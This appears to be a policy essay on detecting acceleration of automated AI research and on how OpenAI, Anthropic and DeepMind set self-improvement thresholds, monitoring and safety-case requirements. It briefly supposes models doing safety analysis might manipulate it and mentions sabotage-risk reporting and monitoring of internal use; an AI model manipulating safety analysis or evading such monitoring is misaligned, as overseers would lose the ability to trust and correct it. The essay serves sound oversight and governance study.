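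Until a bottleneck slows progress, it is hard to tell whether it doesn't exist or hasn't mattered yet, because people with different expectations interpret the same evidence differently. If AI systems struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a lack of general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the AI to the computer, and expects AI to catch up quickly once developers fix it. Similarly, if AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, one person concludes that the rest will follow sooner, while another concludes that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to define and check.

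Both camps can accept Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26%, for example, without changing their forecasts. Evidence about the most advanced tasks would be harder to explain away, but it may come only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung of their ladder to the next. If it took three years to get from engineering to experiments and one to get from experiments to ideas, the last rung might be close. That inference would rest on only two intervals, though, and the last rung could still be much harder than the others.

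Toner and colleagues' conclusion holds for the share of automated tasks, but it is less convincing for measurements that test the reasons behind the disagreement. If researchers with very little computing power found improvements as fast as those with a lot, it would be hard to keep arguing that a shortage of chips will stop an acceleration. The two camps could also write down in advance what they expect and which results would change their minds. For example, someone who believes that human tasks will hold research back should expect the pace of progress to level off even as the automated share keeps rising. Someone who expects AI to keep creating new kinds of work for people should expect the list of human tasks to keep growing.

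### Why some warning is still possible

Because the crossing is smooth in Burtsev's model, people don't need to identify the exact day it happens, as long as they notice the acceleration while they can still respond.

The precision example helps here too. Suppose that observers notice nothing until the growth rate has doubled.

| Returns to research (r) | Time until the growth rate doubles | Software improvement by then | Improvement over the same time at a constant pace |
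|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32 months | 1,000-fold | 150-fold |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 32-fold | 12-fold |
| 1.4 | 8 months | 5.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 2 | 3 months | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |

Early warning is still worth pursuing because the feedback loops that are hardest to detect are weak ones, which cause only slow acceleration. A strong loop can be detected within months, before software has improved very much.

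This is only partly reassuring, though. With r at 1.4, the growth rate first doubles after eight months, then again after four more and a third time after another two. A company that spent four months debating the first doubling would reach the second by the time it finished. With r at 1.1, software improves 1,000-fold before anyone confirms an acceleration, compared with 150-fold over the same period if there were no acceleration. Someone worried about what AI can do should respond to that improvement whether or not it is accelerating.

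The table also assumes that AI already does all the research. Before then, people can track how strong the feedback loop is becoming. If the gain in research effort per index point rose from 9% to 11% and then 13%, a company would have a reason to prepare before the gain reached 15%, even if each figure were uncertain. The company would have to use the same method of measurement each time, so that an error in the method did not look like a trend.

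The effects of automating AI research may also take time to appear elsewhere. Toner and colleagues point out that AI might need new data, or slow trial and error, to become good at work outside AI research. That could give governments time to respond, but only if they knew what was happening inside AI companies. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration could be well under way before the public saw any sign of it.

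Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in companies' own research or don't specify which measures to report. Besides standard reports to governments and auditors, they suggest placing independent inspectors inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. An inspector could track the automated share of research, the division of computing power and the results of unreleased models without waiting for the company to publish them.

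## How developers' thresholds use these points

Developers' thresholds for AI research automation usually combine a candidate breakpoint with a number so that someone can tell whether a company has reached the threshold. They also rely on leading indicators, which appear before the change the threshold is about, and lagging indicators, which appear only once that change is under way.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both kinds. OpenAI still applied this version in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. The current wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds. DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety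 Framework had one threshold for faster AI progress and another for full automation.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Closest candidate | Indicator | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher would have in 2024 | Partial automation | Leading | Tightens security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Superhuman AI researcher | Leading | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
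| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A multiple of past speed | Lagging | The same |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Full automation | Leading | Carries out security, monitoring and review plans |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to speed up further | A multiple of past speed, plus self-sustaining acceleration | Either | The same |
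| DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | A multiple of past speed | Lagging | Reviews safety before release and before large internal deployments |
| DeepMind, automation (2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Full automation | Leading | The same |

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI defines its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, which it equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough to meet it. For the lagging indicator, OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to the model o3, taking four weeks. The same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

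Each indicator makes up for a weakness in the other. A company can test whether an agent is a superhuman research scientist before letting it run the research, but the framework doesn't specify how far above human level the agent has to be. The speed of progress is easier to observe, but the company can observe it only after months of fast progress.

The lagging indicator might come first. In the AI 2027 forecast, research is already 5 times as fast four months before the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If "several months" means four, both of OpenAI's indicators would appear at about the same time. This comparison is rough because the forecast leaves out growth in computing power, while OpenAI's measure of calendar time includes it. Benjamin Jones's model also allows a tenfold acceleration while people still do a fifth of their old tasks, so a company could reach Critical through speed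 alone, well before full automation.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that the lagging indicator comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress at the old pace. At five times that pace, this progress would take about seven months. Even a three-month wait would allow 15 months' worth. The post also objects that OpenAI never precisely defines a generation of progress, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

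The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This would replace a speed threshold that nobody has defined with one that outsiders could check, and it could trigger before any acceleration. But a horizon that long can't yet be measured well, because two months is about 330 working hours, roughly 18 times the longest task METR has timed people on.

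OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, it had not yet specified them, so reaching Critical would have stopped development for as long as that took. The first real case was in cybersecurity. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached Critical, and it also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation and described stronger safeguards for release.

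Self-improvement would be a harder case. Many safeguards against cyberattacks restrict what customers can do with a model, but a model that speeds up AI research creates risk inside the company before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers that earlier period. It calls for isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A model also has to pass a review before staff use it and another before release. These checks depend on what the company is about to do with a model, so they apply even if nobody can tell how fast research is going.

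### Anthropic's two routes to one threshold

Anthropic's substitution route is close to the point at which AI automates the last human task, but it covers only research scientists and research engineers, so managers could still choose the company's direction. The route also allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff. If the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year, this brings the threshold forward by about eight months compared with requiring equal cost.

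The acceleration route requires as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scaleup in one year, because two ordinary years of progress give 9 × 9. Anthropic stresses that this is different from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling an input needn't double progress.

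The threshold depends as much on the baseline as on the factor of two. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Measured against that older trend, the speed-up of April 2024 would already have come close to a doubling, with very little help from AI. The current policy's baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

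In July 2026, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be reached if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but progress was steady or slowing because other sources of improvement were running out. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Of the thresholds in the table, this one is the closest to self-sustaining acceleration.

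A doubled pace is still a poor indicator of when acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Anthropic's requirement that further acceleration be likely helps exclude a one-off gain, such as a better coding tool. But a weak feedback loop could sustain itself for more than two years before the pace doubled.

Earlier versions of the policy used a different threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the ability to fully automate entry-level research work from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

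### What Anthropic does after crossing

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

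The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automation threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, run systematic alignment tests, and keep central logs of all critical AI development. AI would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also promises an external review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits information important for judging the risk.

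The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor malicious employees could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. The evidence must meet a very high standard because AI may have done much of the safety analysis and may be able to manipulate it.

Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety case. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks such measures, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause.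 A breakpoint that every company recognised would not solve this problem, because stopping there first could still be unsafe if competitors continued.

### The crossing in November 2026

Anthropic has since reported reaching its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the disclosure changed across three versions of the company's share prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it might soon reach the threshold. On November 10, it said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

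One day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's progress. But they show that a threshold based on the pace of research doesn't fit neatly into a system of approving models one at a time.

The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the researchers involved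 at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, since METR's later assessment gave a range of 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took that assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its line, four days before the company said so. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, it is evidence that the trend is likely to speed up further, which is the policy's other requirement.

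Anthropic could act on a forecast because the trigger in its policy is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. This turns a measure that would normally lag into a leading indicator, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus doesn't identify the models Anthropic had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected from them.

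More outside access could reduce this problem. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could check whether the forecasts were reasonable, though the public would still have to trust their judgement.

### A line with a safety margin

If no point passes all four tests of a natural breakpoint, a developer could still choose the most important change it expects and set a threshold some distance before it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls strong autonomous research ability a natural deadline. A deadline only has to be late enough to leave time for preparation and early enough that the safeguards are ready when the company needs them, so it doesn't have to mark the moment when danger begins.

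OpenAI's High level works this way. OpenAI says that reaching High may mean self-improvement is beginning to accelerate, and that by then the company needs to have made significant progress on the safeguards for Critical. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

Choosing the margin is difficult. Suppose a company wants to act before AI doubles the pace of progress, and the true speed-up could be 1.5 times its estimate, as METR's range allows. It would have to act at a measured speed-up of about 1.3. If the safeguards also take six months to build and the pace of progress is doubling every year, that falls to about 0.94, so the company would have to act before it had measured any acceleration. With errors and delays this large, a company has to start building the safeguards without waiting for the measurement.

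Anthropic's original policy called for a numerical margin, a buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up between a tested model and a threshold. The company removed this requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. A fixed margin also brings back the original problem, since a rival can ask why the buffer should be sixfold and not fourfold.

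Still, when a margin is measured from a real change, people can debate its size on grounds other than preference. For example, a company that wants a smaller margin can show that its measurements have improved or that it can install the safeguards faster.

### A conventional line

Developers could instead set thresholds without looking for a breakpoint, because a steady tenfold speed-up in AI research would make many safety procedures too slow even without further acceleration.

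The gap between risk reports, measured in AI progress, grows in proportion to the speed of that progress, so the gap can become dangerous without any natural breakpoint. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days. At twice the old pace, six to twelve months' worth of progress would occur between reports. At ten times the old pace, two and a half to five years' worth would occur between reports, and another ten months' worth during the review.

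This also suggests a reasoned way to choose a conventional line. If a company decides that no more than a year's worth of progress at the old pace should pass between risk reports, it can allow a speed-up of up to 2 if it reports every six months, or up to 4 if it reports every three months. The one-year limit is a choice, but once it is set, the permitted speed-up depends on how quickly people can check the work.

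The steady tenfold case would reach OpenAI's Critical level after several months. It probably wouldn't reach Anthropic's threshold by the acceleration route if the pace had clearly levelled off, because Anthropic's policy requires further acceleration to be likely. That requirement follows from Anthropic's aim of detecting recursive self-improvement, but anyone who thinks speed is dangerous in itself would find it incomplete. Anthropic could address this by adding a simple limit on speed alongside its existing threshold.

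The main objection to a conventional line is that a company can move it under pressure. But companies also move lines meant to track a natural breakpoint. Anthropic introduced its threshold in February 2026 and revised the definition in April and July, publishing both revisions with its reasons. Like a speed limit, a conventional line for AI research would need an outside authority, or at least an agreement among the leading companies, to hold under pressure.

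The harm from a misplaced threshold also depends on what happens when a company reaches it. If the company must halt all development, it has a strong reason to dispute every measurement. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2026 that thresholds trigger a shift of resources. A company might, for example, move 10% of its research chips to safety work when progress is 1.5 times as fast and 30% when it is twice as fast. A mistake about the exact speed would then do less harm, and the company could reverse the shift if the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error.

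If the acceleration is real, shifting resources protects less than a halt. In Burtsev's basic model, giving AI research fewer chips slows the growth of a lead but doesn't move the boundary above which leads grow. The shift would allow more time and support safety research, but the acceleration could continue.
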